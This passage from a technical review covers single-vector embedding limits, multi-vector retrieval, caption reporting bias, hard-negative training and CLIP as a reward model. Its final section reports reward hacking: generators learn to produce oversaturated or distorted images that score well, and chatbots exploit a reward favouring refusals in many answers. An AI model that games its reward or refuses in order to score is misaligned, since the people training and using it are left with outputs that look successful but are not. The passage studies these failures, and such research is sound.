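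If four documents have embeddings of two numbers each, scaled to length 1, they lie on a circle, in an order we can label A, B, C, D. A query is another point on the circle, and its top two results are the two nearest documents, which are always neighbours. A search can therefore return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A and C or B and D. With three numbers per embedding, the documents can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A query halfway between any two of them scores 0.58 with those two and −0.58 with the others, so a search can return any of the six pairs.

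Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general bound. Suppose that for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query must score each document in the set at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. If the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and length 1, then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)^{d}$$

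The left side is the number of possible result sets. The proof compares the queries for two different sets. One query scores some document $i$ at least $2\gamma$ higher than some document $j$, and the other scores $j$ at least $2\gamma$ higher than $i$, so the queries must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Dividing the volume of the large ball by the volume of one small ball gives the bound.

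With a required gap of 0.2 ($\gamma = 0.1$) and a million documents, the bound gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The number needed can be higher. In the four-document case, the bound would allow a single dimension, since 11 is more than 6, but the circle shows that even two are too few.

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the size of the required gap. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if any positive gap will do, $2k+1$ dimensions suffice for sets of size $k$ (five for sets of two), however many documents there are. But such gaps can be too small to use in practice. For 50,000 documents, a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a gap of only about $10^{-20}$,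 far below the precision of stored embeddings.

Bangachev and colleagues also proved that getting close to the largest possible gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. This number grows slowly with the size of the collection, so the requirement is modest when each query has few right answers. It becomes large when any large combination of documents can be the right answer to a query.

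The bound applies to every loss, but the choice of loss affects how close training comes to it. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly with InfoNCE, without any text, they needed 12 dimensions to make every pair of 46 documents retrievable. In a similar experiment, Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE.

### The LIMIT dataset

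Weller and colleagues turned the idea into a search task called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries is a search for the people who like a particular thing. Every query has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that group. The table shows the percentage of right answers that appear in the top 100 results for the full collection, and in the top two when the collection contains only those 46 people.

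| Model | Full collection, top 100 | 46 people, top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding (2025) | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 benefits from exact word matches, and replacing the words in the documents with synonyms lowered its score on the small version by 89 percent. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

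The number of dimensions cannot explain these failures, because the three single-vector models have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions and 12 were enough for the small version. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar examples to test whether unfamiliar text caused the failures. At most 2.8 percent of the right answers then appeared in the top ten, so they ruled this explanation out.

S and colleagues got a very different result with a small Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning it on some of LIMIT's queries raised the share of right answers in the top ten from 1 to 40 percent on the remaining queries. However, every right answer now appeared in the top 50, so the model had probably learned which 46 people are ever the answer. Choosing ten of those 46 at random would already find 22 percent of the right answers.

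Other results from the same paper are better evidence that training helps. Fine-tuning on queries that name two things raised the top-ten score from 3 to 33 percent on a version of LIMIT with different, simpler words for the things people like. Poor performance on LIMIT is thus at least partly a training failure, though a hard one to fix. Fine-tuning on LIMIT also cut the single-vector model's top-100 score on MS MARCO from 63 to 38 percent. After fine-tuning, a multi-vector model scored at least 98 percent on LIMIT's top-ten test and lost only one point on MS MARCO.

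### Several vectors per document

A *multi-vector* model such as ColBERT stores a vector for every token of a document. To score the document, it finds the best match for each query vector and averages the results:

$$S(Q,D) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{p\in D}\, q^{\top}p$$

The system can still compute the document vectors in advance, as with a dual encoder. But the maximum lets a document satisfy a condition by matching any one of several alternatives, and the average gives a higher score to documents that satisfy all the conditions.

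Suppose a shopper wants a black or brown jacket in denim or satin, and each colour and material has its own dimension. A simple single-vector model adds up the dimensions named in a text and scales the sum to length 1. A multi-vector model keeps one vector for each condition in the query and one for each property of the jacket.

| Jacket | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white, in denim | 0.58 | 0.71 |
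| Black and brown, in linen | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Both jackets match two of the shopper's words, so their single-vector scores are equal, although the linen jacket fails the second condition. A better single-vector model could handle this small case, but *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proved that the resources such a model needs can grow exponentially.

In their construction, a query has $m$ conditions, each with $4m^2$ alternatives. The number of dimensions a single vector needs to rank all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones grows exponentially with $m$, while multi-vector representations need only on the order of $m^6$ numbers. An earlier proof by Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, concerned approximating the multi-vector scores themselves. Agarwal and colleagues showed that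 a single vector of modest size can still rank Jayaram's documents correctly.

The new theorem establishes a limit of single vectors, but its constants are very large. Even with two conditions, each document in the construction has more than 700 million vectors. We therefore cannot tell from the proof at what point an ordinary search would reach the limit.

Agarwal and colleagues also built ANDOR, a test with 50,000 artificial product descriptions. Each query sets seven to nine conditions, each with several acceptable values. Exactly two products satisfy all the conditions, and many others fail only one. Without fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT found 87 percent more of the right products in its top 100 than the best single-vector model. After fine-tuning on 800 queries, its advantage over two single-vector models averaged 58 percent.

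The best-controlled comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, which can output either one vector or several. After both outputs were fine-tuned together, the multi-vector version found 105 percent more of the right products than the single-vector version in the top two results, and 62 percent more in the top 100. Agarwal and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of a fundamental gap between what single and multiple vectors can express.

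The experiment alone cannot establish that. Every test query has two right answers, so five dimensions would be enough to rank the results correctly for all of them, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Jina's single vector has 2,048 dimensions, so the gap reflects what the model learned to compute from text rather than a limit on what a vector of that size can express for these queries. The multi-vector version also stores more. It uses 128 numbers per token, so a 100-token description takes 12,800. A comparison at equal storage would show how much of the advantage comes from keeping the vectors separate.

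## Whether the loss, the captions or the single vector is at fault

Researchers have blamed these failures on captions that leave out details, on a loss that can fall without the model learning those details, and on the use of a single vector to hold everything. All three explanations can be partly true, but each calls for a different fix. Better captions would not help if the single vector were the limit, and storing more vectors would only help if the encoder had learned the detail in the first place. The most useful experiments therefore change one of the three and hold the other two fixed.

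### What people leave out of captions

Kamath and colleagues trace the failures to *reporting bias*, people's tendency to leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. They draw on Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which hold that speakers give as much information as the situation calls for and no more. Someone who photographs a cat beside a dog usually writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats" and rarely tells the reader anything useful. People also rarely mention that something is missing from a picture unless someone would expect to see it.

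To measure the bias, they searched captions for keywords and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimate that 0.1 percent of LAION-2B captions state a visible spatial relation, 0.1 percent a negation and 0.2 percent an order in time, compared with 1.7 percent for counts. The word "black" appears in 3.2 percent. The negation search covered only "not" and "n't", so it missed captions with "no" or "without", and its figure is probably too low. Even 0.1 percent of LAION-2B is about two million captions, or 33 in a batch the size of CLIP's.

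CLIP models trained on LAION did poorly on the rare kinds of detail. They scored 26 to 31 percent on What's Up, where guessing gives 25, and 52 to 59 percent on telling "before" from "after", where guessing gives 50. They did better on counting, scoring 43 to 64 percent where guessing gives 11, but the test images came from LAION and the models may have trained on them.

In the negation test, each picture showed an object with three of four listed attributes, and the model had to choose the caption saying that the object was "not" the fourth. The models scored 12 to 13 percent, half of what guessing would give. For both negated attributes and negated objects, CLIP's accuracy was about 100 percent minus its recognition accuracy, because it answered correctly on the images where it had misrecognised the attribute or object. Kamath and colleagues conclude that CLIP ignores the negation completely.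 The test shows only that "not" did not change which caption scored highest, so it could have missed small shifts like those in the audio models.

More data helped little. Across 32 models trained on 80 million to two billion captions, extra computing power did not improve performance on spatial relations or order in time, and the error rate on negation stayed near 87 percent. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. A model whose training data included translated captions from other languages scored lower on three of the four tests, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave the same things out of their captions.

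People do write such details when asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's instructions, two captions contained a negation and eight contained a spatial relation. When the instructions asked for both, 52 captions contained a negation and 14 contained a spatial relation. Asking only for longer captions roughly doubled the share with counts and spatial relations but produced no negations.

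The evidence that targeted captions would repair a contrastive encoder is weaker. The training experiment used LLaVA, which generates text. LLaVA scored 50.7 percent on the counting test when 7 percent of its fine-tuning examples involved counting, and 54.4 percent when 39 percent did. Molmo, another generative model, scored much higher than LLaVA on What's Up even though its training text had fewer true spatial relations (2.2 against 4.7 percent). But Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects, which the caption counts leave out.

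Kamath and colleagues also point out that contrastive models can ignore words that do occur in their training captions. A count or relation usually comes after the main objects, which are enough to find the right image. The relational training runs described earlier support this, as does the fact that text-search models struggle with negation even though it is common in ordinary writing. Better captions therefore help a model learn a detail only if the loss also rewards learning it.

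### Encoders that the loss cannot tell apart

In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss itself does not determine whether a model encodes word order and other details. Like Daunhawer and colleagues, they assume that an image and its caption share only some of their hidden causes. They model the caption as a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the shared causes and on the tokens before it.

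The proofs need several idealised assumptions:

- The functions that produce images and tokens from the hidden causes are smooth and have smooth inverses.
- The hidden causes vary continuously, with positive probability density almost everywhere.
- The encoders are smooth and have exactly as many outputs as there are shared causes.
- Training pairs are unlimited, and text consists of continuous vectors instead of separate words.

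The proofs also replace InfoNCE with a simpler loss like the one Cai and colleagues used. Under these assumptions, an optimal pair of encoders recovers the shared causes, up to an invertible transformation. Chen and colleagues then argue that a second text encoder can reach the same minimum and still fail to distinguish a text from certain edited versions of it.

Suppose this second encoder gives "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" the same embedding, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. According to the theorem, the encoder can also give that embedding to any sentence that takes the word in each position from one version or the other. One such sentence is "a white dog and a black cat play", which means something else. Similar theorems cover replaced words and added words such as "no".

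This result is narrower than it sounds. A text encoder that gives the original and swapped captions the same embedding can be optimal only if the swapped captions are absent from training or the difference between the captions is not part of what images and captions share. If the training data contain both captions, each with its own image, an optimal image encoder gives the two images different embeddings. The text encoder's single embedding can't match both, so its loss goes up. For added words, the theorem's condition is that the optimal encoder already gives both captions the same embedding, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The theorems are therefore partly about data, since they mainly describe what an encoder may do with captions that training never required it to distinguish.

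Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not determine which encoder training will find. As evidence that blind encoders occur, they measured how well CLIP's embeddings separate original captions from edited ones. The A-distance they used runs from 0 for indistinguishable groups to 2 for perfectly separate ones. For captions with swapped words, it was 1.06 without hard-negative training and 1.91 with it. A blind encoder would score 0, but on the usual definition, 1.06 means that a classifier could tell original from swapped captions about 76 percent of the time. Probes can also recover which colour belongs to which shape from CLIP's text embeddings, so CLIP is not the blind encoder of the theorem, at least for simple captions.

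### The record of hard negatives

Adding edited captions to the training batches removes the freedom that the theorems describe. How much this helps depends heavily on the test. In SugarCrepe, a model must score a correct caption higher than an edited one. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, and both must score higher than the edited one. Peleg and colleagues compared several fine-tuned versions of CLIP on these two tests and on Winoground. The table gives the percentage correct, using only the swapped captions for SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++.

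| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 62.7 | 45.7 | 8.7 |
| NegCLIP | 76.5 | 56.4 | 8.0 |
| TripletCLIP | 69.6 | 43.4 | 8.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 32.2 | 4.7 |
| CLIC | 73.7 | 61.1 | 9.2 |

TripletCLIP trains on edited captions and on generated images that match them. DAC-LLM trains on edited versions of long captions written by a language model. Both scored higher than the original CLIP on SugarCrepe but lower on SugarCrepe++. They became more sensitive to wording without becoming better at recognising a correct description when it was worded differently.

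Peleg and colleagues' own method, CLIC, places two unrelated photographs side by side, joins their captions and swaps one word between them to make the hard negative. Each joined image also has four correct captions, including one with the sentences in reverse order. Every second training step uses ordinary single images to keep the model close to CLIP. CLIC updates only the text encoder and needs no language model to write the negatives.

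CLIC's gain on SugarCrepe++ is large, but its best version scored only 10.7 percent on Winoground. There was also little progress on a version of SugarCrepe++ that compares captions only with other captions, where the model in the table scored 27.9 percent on swapped words and CLIP scored 25.9. Fine-tuning improved the match between captions and images but barely taught the text encoder to place a caption closer to its paraphrase than to a version with words swapped.

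Harder edits bring small further gains. Chen and colleagues edited captions twice before adding them to the training of NegCLIP and TripletCLIP. Accuracy, averaged over seven kinds of edit, rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

The improvement almost disappeared on a test with unfamiliar images. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) built BiSCoR-Ctrl from pairs of rendered scenes that contain the same elements in different combinations. The pass rule is the same as CompoSET's, so guessing passes 16.7 percent of the time. CLIP passed 1.4 percent, NegCLIP 1.8 and TripletCLIP 1.2, and three other models with specialised training scored between 1.2 and 1.7. A test this strict could miss a modest improvement, and CLIC was not tested.

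Hard negatives can also damage other abilities. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that NegCLIP scored 55.7 percent on ImageNet and DAC-LLM 51.1, compared with 63.3 for CLIP. The paper proposes changing the positive pairs instead. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match from a bag of words than a long caption is, because many pictures contain a couch and something else that is red.

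Their method, C²LIP, extracts such phrases from ordinary captions and trains SigLIP to match each phrase with the whole image. An additional loss matches the phrase with a mixture of patch vectors, each weighted by its similarity to the phrase. This step is used only in training, so the finished model still compares one vector per image with one per caption.

Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP in the ordinary way for comparison with C²LIP. Average accuracy on SugarCrepe was 81.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.6 percent with C²LIP, and matching phrases with whole images accounted for 3.6 points of the 3.9-point gain. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe++, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.2 percent, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.9 to 73.5 percent. Both runs used the same captions and the same form of embedding, so the gain came from what the encoder was trained to match.

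Pham and colleagues also blame pooling, which they say completely destroys the association between nouns and their attributes. The probes described earlier contradict this for simple scenes. C²LIP's own improvement on swapped attributes also contradicts it, because the model still uses a single pooled vector.

### The proof against a single vector

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) claim in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is in the space of unit vectors itself, not just in how the model is trained. They set out conditions that an ideal space should meet for image content, binding, spatial relations and negation, and argue that a space that represents content correctly must fail on each of the other three.

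The argument about binding has two steps. Write $\mathbf{i}(x)$ for the embedding of an image of object $x$, and $\mathbf{t}(a)$ for the text embedding of an attribute $a$. An image of two objects should be similar to each of them and dissimilar to all others. Kang and colleagues choose the embedding that maximises its similarity to the two objects minus its similarity to the rest. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the solution is

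$$\mathbf{i}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\rVert}$$

They then model an attribute as a small shift towards its text embedding:

$$\mathbf{i}(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x) + p\,\mathbf{t}(a)$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ keeps the length at 1. A red cube with a blue sphere then gives a sum of four vectors, for cube, sphere, red and blue. A blue cube with a red sphere gives the same four vectors and so the same embedding.

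The proof's weak point is the step from the conditions to these formulas. The condition on content requires only that an image score higher with the objects it contains than with those it lacks. Many embeddings satisfy it, but the proof considers only the one that maximises a particular total. The embeddings in the following invented example have one extra number for binding.

| Image | Cube | Sphere | Red | Blue | Binding |
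|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the word "cube" scores 0.45 with each image, and "cone", which has a dimension of its own, scores 0. If each full caption has the same embedding as its image, it scores 1.0 with the right image and 0.6 with the wrong one. A single cosine score therefore captures both content and binding in this example.

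Multiplication can produce the extra number. Suppose red and cube count as 1, and blue and sphere as −1. Multiplying colour by shape for each object and averaging over the objects gives (1 × 1 + −1 × −1)/2 = 1 for the first scene and −1 for the second. Uselis and colleagues found multiplicative interactions of this general kind in the small dual encoders that learned to bind new combinations. They dispute the claimed conflict because those encoders recognised both properties and whole objects in the same space. Kang and colleagues did check that adding random noise to their formula would not make binding possible, but random noise, unlike this product, does not depend on which colour is paired with which shape.

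The proof about negation has a similar gap. Its conclusion is that the embedding of "not chair" must be the exact opposite of the chair's, which would make "not chair" closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin". This doesn't follow if negated texts can also share a direction $n$. If "not $x$" has the embedding $(n-x)/\sqrt{2}$, and $n$, chair and penguin are at right angles, then "not chair" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "not penguin", 0 with "penguin" and −0.71 with a picture of a chair. These embeddings meet all the stated conditions on negation.

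In the proof for spatial relations, two images that differ in both position and relation get exactly opposite vectors. Giving each position and each relation a separate direction avoids the contradiction. The proofs do show that an embedding cannot record binding if it is only a sum of independent vectors for objects and properties. The dimension bound from the previous section is a sounder limit on single vectors, but it limits how many combinations they can rank, not whether one vector can hold both content and binding.

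### Comparing patches with words

Kang and colleagues' repair does not depend on the proof. They keep CLIP's encoders frozen and compute the cosine similarity between every image patch and every text token, which gives a *dense similarity map* of 197 by 30 numbers. The rows for words such as "above" and "not" contain little useful information, so they replace each of these rows with a fixed random pattern specific to the word. A small convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 examples, then turns the map into a score.

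Training on COCO photographs raised accuracy on What's Up from 30.5 to 63.7 percent. On a test of colour binding in rendered scenes, where guessing gives 25 percent, accuracy rose from 20.2 to 39.9 percent. The gain on NegBench's COCO questions was smaller, from 41.5 to 48.6 percent. Accuracy at naming flower species fell from 67.7 to 43.7 percent.

As controls, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the synthetic scenes they had used for another version of the scorer, and trained a small network to score pairs of pooled embeddings. Both stayed at about 25 percent on What's Up, while the convolutional network using dense maps reached 62.6 percent. The researchers take this as confirmation that pooled embeddings cannot be fixed. However, a small transformer given the same dense maps scored only 29.4 percent, so a scorer can fail even when its input contains the necessary information. Without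 the fixed patterns for relation words, the convolutional network scored 48.6 percent, so part of the gain came from singling out those words.

Miranda and colleagues tested patch-level matching in two ways, also with frozen encoders. They first cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", found the best crop for each phrase and averaged the similarities. CLIP's score on BiSCoR-Ctrl rose from 1.4 to 24.9 percent, and that of a large SigLIP 2 model rose from 4.8 to 56.4 percent. Nearly all of CLIP's gain was on colour and material, and its score on quantity fell from 3.3 to 2.5 percent. The encoder doesn't have to bind attributes to objects when a crop contains only one object, so this experiment moves the problem to the program that makes the crops and phrases.

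They then trained a small transformer to find the correspondences itself from all the patch and token vectors. The version for CLIP had 13.3 million parameters, about 9 percent as many as CLIP. The table compares the transformer with two controls. All three were trained on ordinary COCO captions without hard negatives. Perception Encoder is a newer dual encoder.

| Method | CLIP on BiSCoR-Ctrl | Perception Encoder on BiSCoR-Ctrl |
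|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning both encoders | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Transformer on the two pooled embeddings | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Transformer on patches and tokens | 15.1 | 30.0 |

On BiVLC, whose photographs resemble the training data, fine-tuned CLIP scored 47.5 percent, about as well as the patch transformer at 45.7 percent. Only the patch transformer also improved results on the rendered scenes. Adding hard negatives to the patch transformer's training raised CLIP's BiVLC score to 61.3 percent but lowered Perception Encoder's BiSCoR-Ctrl score from 30.0 to 24.0.

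Miranda and colleagues conclude that comparing pooled embeddings is the main bottleneck. The table supports this for learning from photographs, although CLIP's 15.1 percent is still slightly below chance. The table does not show that the pooled embeddings lack binding information. The linear map described earlier recovered colour binding from CLIP's pooled embeddings, but it was trained on rendered scenes, whereas the transformer here had to transfer what it learned from photographs. The patch transformer also processes image and text together, like a cross-encoder, so a search system would have to run it on every candidate.

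### Which repair fixed which failure

The table lists these results alongside the main repairs from earlier sections. The numbers are percentages correct on different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Change | What stayed the same | Failure | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More web captions and larger models (Kamath and colleagues) | Kind of caption, loss, single vector | Spatial relations | Near guessing throughout |
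| A true relation in every caption | Loss, single vector | Spatial relations | At guessing throughout |
| Checked counting captions | Loss, single vector | Counting | 32.9 → 44.3 |
| Checked counting captions and a counting loss | Single vector | Counting | 32.9 → 75.9 |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice training | Single vector | Negation | 39.2 → 54.4 |
| Phrases as extra partners (Pham and colleagues) | Captions, single vector | Swapped attributes | 74.2 → 78.8 |
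| Hard negatives for the text encoder (Peleg and colleagues) | Image embeddings, single vector | Swapped words | 45.7 → 61.1 |
| A linear map on text embeddings | Both encoders, single vector | Colour binding | 58 → 95 |
| Dense similarity maps (Kang and colleagues) | Both encoders | Spatial relations | 30.5 → 63.7 |
| Patch-to-word transformer (Miranda and colleagues) | Both encoders | Binding in unfamiliar scenes | 8.5 → 30.0 |

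A successful repair does not prove that the part it changed caused the failure. A scorer that reads patches could compensate for an encoder whose training did not require it to put relations into its pooled vector. But if a repair works while keeping the single vector, the vector was not what prevented success on that test. Most colour-binding failures in simple scenes therefore have another cause, since changing the comparison was enough to fix them, and so does much of the failure to count.

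Counting is also the only case in the table where an experiment varied the captions and the loss separately. Changing both helped far more than changing either alone, as expected if captions supply the detail and the loss determines whether the encoder uses it. The case against the single vector is strongest for spatial relations in photographs, where only methods that use the patches have produced large gains. But the small encoders that learned left and right from rows of pixels show that a single vector can represent such a relation when training rewards it.

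## Contrastive models as reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its *reward*, a number that rates each outcome. A formula for the reward is difficult to write for a goal like "a robot kneeling". A model such as CLIP can supply the reward instead, because its similarity score already rates how well an image matches a text. Errors in the score are a greater risk here than in a search engine, where an error spoils one list of results. In training, the system learns to produce whatever scores highest, including outcomes that the score overrates.

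### A sentence as the goal

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot. At each step, CLIP's image encoder embeds a camera view of the robot, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of a sentence describing the goal. If $s$ is the state of the simulation, $i(s)$ the embedding of its camera view and $t(l)$ the embedding of the sentence $l$, the reward is

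$$R(s) = \frac{t(l)^{\top} i(s)}{\lVert t(l)\rVert\,\lVert i(s)\rVert}$$

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half of the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Its round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish them. A more detailed goal sentence might not help, since adding a false detail to a caption often raises its CLIP score.

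CLIP's success as a reward model also depended on how the simulator looked. With the original colours and camera position, the robot knelt in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position then raised it to 100 percent.

Model size also made a large difference. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models but had a success rate of zero with the other three, even though the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the remaining limitations. They may be right about poses, but Kamath and colleagues later found that scale did not improve CLIP models' performance on spatial relations.

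An appendix to the paper derives when such a reward agrees with the goal. Suppose each state either meets the goal or does not, and all embeddings have length 1. The correlation between CLIP's reward and success is then proportional to

$$t(l)^{\top}\big(\mu_{\text{goal}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\mu_{\text{goal}}$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ are the average image embeddings of the two kinds of state. As with the captions about left and right, this product is zero if the sentence is at right angles to the difference between the averages. A property that is present but unread is therefore as useless to this reward as one that is missing.

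### When two outcomes get the same score

Training usually penalises the system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a known formula for the best result under this penalty. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an outcome $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the trained system produces it with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

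where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Two outcomes with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so training cannot change the ratio between them.

Suppose an image generator has to draw "a red cube and a blue sphere", the reward does not depend on which colour goes with which shape, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

| Picture | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
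| Right colours | 0.3 | 30% | 46% |
| Swapped colours | 0.3 | 30% | 46% |
| One object missing | 0.2 | 40% | 8% |

The share of correct pictures rises by half because the generator leaves out fewer objects, but the share with swapped colours also rises by half. The higher success rate therefore doesn't prove that the reward can distinguish correct pictures from those with swapped colours.

Exact ties are rare in practice, and near-ties can be worse. A popular training method called GRPO generates a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. Each output's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

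$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a group has four pictures. Two have plain backgrounds and score 0.310, and two have bright backgrounds and score 0.312. Each pair contains one picture with the right colours and one with swapped colours. The advantages are −1 for both plain pictures and 1 for both bright ones. Training favours bright backgrounds as strongly as if the scores had been 0.2 and 0.4, but it doesn't favour the right colours over the swapped ones.

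### Better counting and binding from CLIP scores

Despite CLIP's weaknesses, training on its scores can improve counting and binding. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Show-o with CLIP as the reward. Their method, Mask-GRPO, adapts GRPO to generators that fill in an image piece by piece. The table gives the percentage of correct images on GenEval, a benchmark whose style of prompt did not appear in the training data.

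| Type of prompt | Show-o | After Mask-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 52 | 90 |
| Counting | 49 | 69 |
| A colour for each object | 28 | 59 |
| Relative position | 11 | 35 |

Luo, Hu and colleagues argue that CLIP's scores do not need to measure a picture's correctness in absolute terms, because GRPO uses only the relative scores within a group. This is partly right. Anything that raises all the scores in a group equally cancels out. A slight tendency to score correct pictures higher can also be enough when training repeats the comparison many times, and CLIP does somewhat better than chance at both counting and colour binding.

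Some of the improvement does not require such a preference, as in the cube and sphere example. A picture that lacks one of the objects cannot have the right colours, so drawing both objects more often also raises the colour score. If the share of complete pictures with the right colours had stayed the same, the colour score would have risen from 28 to about 48 percent (28 × 90/52), a rise equal to two thirds of the actual gain. The same calculation accounts for a third of the gain on position. These are rough estimates, because each part of GenEval uses different prompts. The rest of the gains suggests that CLIP's scores carried some information about colours and positions, or that training made the generator better at following prompts in general.

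To test their explanation, Luo, Hu and colleagues took ten prompts, such as "a photo of four giraffes", and generated one correct picture for each. They compared each picture's CLIP score for its own prompt with its scores for prompts that gave half or twice the number. The prompt with the right number scored highest all ten times, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. All the scores fell between 28 and 39.

This check compares different texts for the same picture, whereas GRPO compares different pictures for the same text. The check therefore cannot detect whether CLIP scores brightly coloured pictures higher whatever the prompt, a bias that could outweigh the count in a GRPO group. The wrong numbers were also off by a factor of two, so we don't know whether CLIP would rank four clocks above five, and the check did not cover colours. A closer test would have CLIP rank several pictures for one prompt, some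 with the right count and some with a wrong one.

Another of their experiments is consistent with the problem of near-ties. Mask-GRPO discards groups in which CLIP's scores vary unusually little and generates new ones. The overall GenEval score rose from 53 to 73 percent with this filter, compared with 60 percent without it.

### Pictures that earn high scores

Training against an imperfect reward can raise the reward while making the results worse, which is known as *reward hacking*. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on three rewards. Only HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between images, is based on a contrastive model. The other two were Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture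 matches its prompt.

With HPS, the pictures became vivid and oversaturated. Their HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but they matched their prompts less well, and the other measures began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. With the detector or ORM, the generator produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All three rewards led to distorted or duplicated objects, such as extra limbs. Combining HPS with the detector only partly reduced the problems.

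Hong and colleagues then tested eight existing rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had such defects and one that did not. The table shows how often each reward scored the intact picture higher, with ties counting as half.

| Reward | Built on | Intact picture higher |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP, fine-tuned on preferences | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | A small network on CLIP's image features | 42% |
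| ImageReward | BLIP, combining image and text before scoring | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 58% |
| ORM | Multimodal language model | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | Multimodal language model | 65% |
| DeQA | Multimodal language model | 51% |
| MANIQA | Image-quality model | 39% |

The two rewards built on CLIP performed near or below chance, but so did some of the others. The detector and ORM gave tied scores to about 70 percent of the pairs, so most defects did not affect their rewards. A language model given an instruction optimised for spotting defects was right 80 percent of the time. Adding its score to HPS during training raised a measure of realism from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

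Reward hacking is also common where no contrastive model is involved. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots that answer questions about images, using rewards based on fixed rules, keywords or a language model's judgement. When the reward checked only the structure of an answer and favoured refusals, a small model exploited it in 43 percent of its answers, and a model sixteen times larger still did so in 18 percent.

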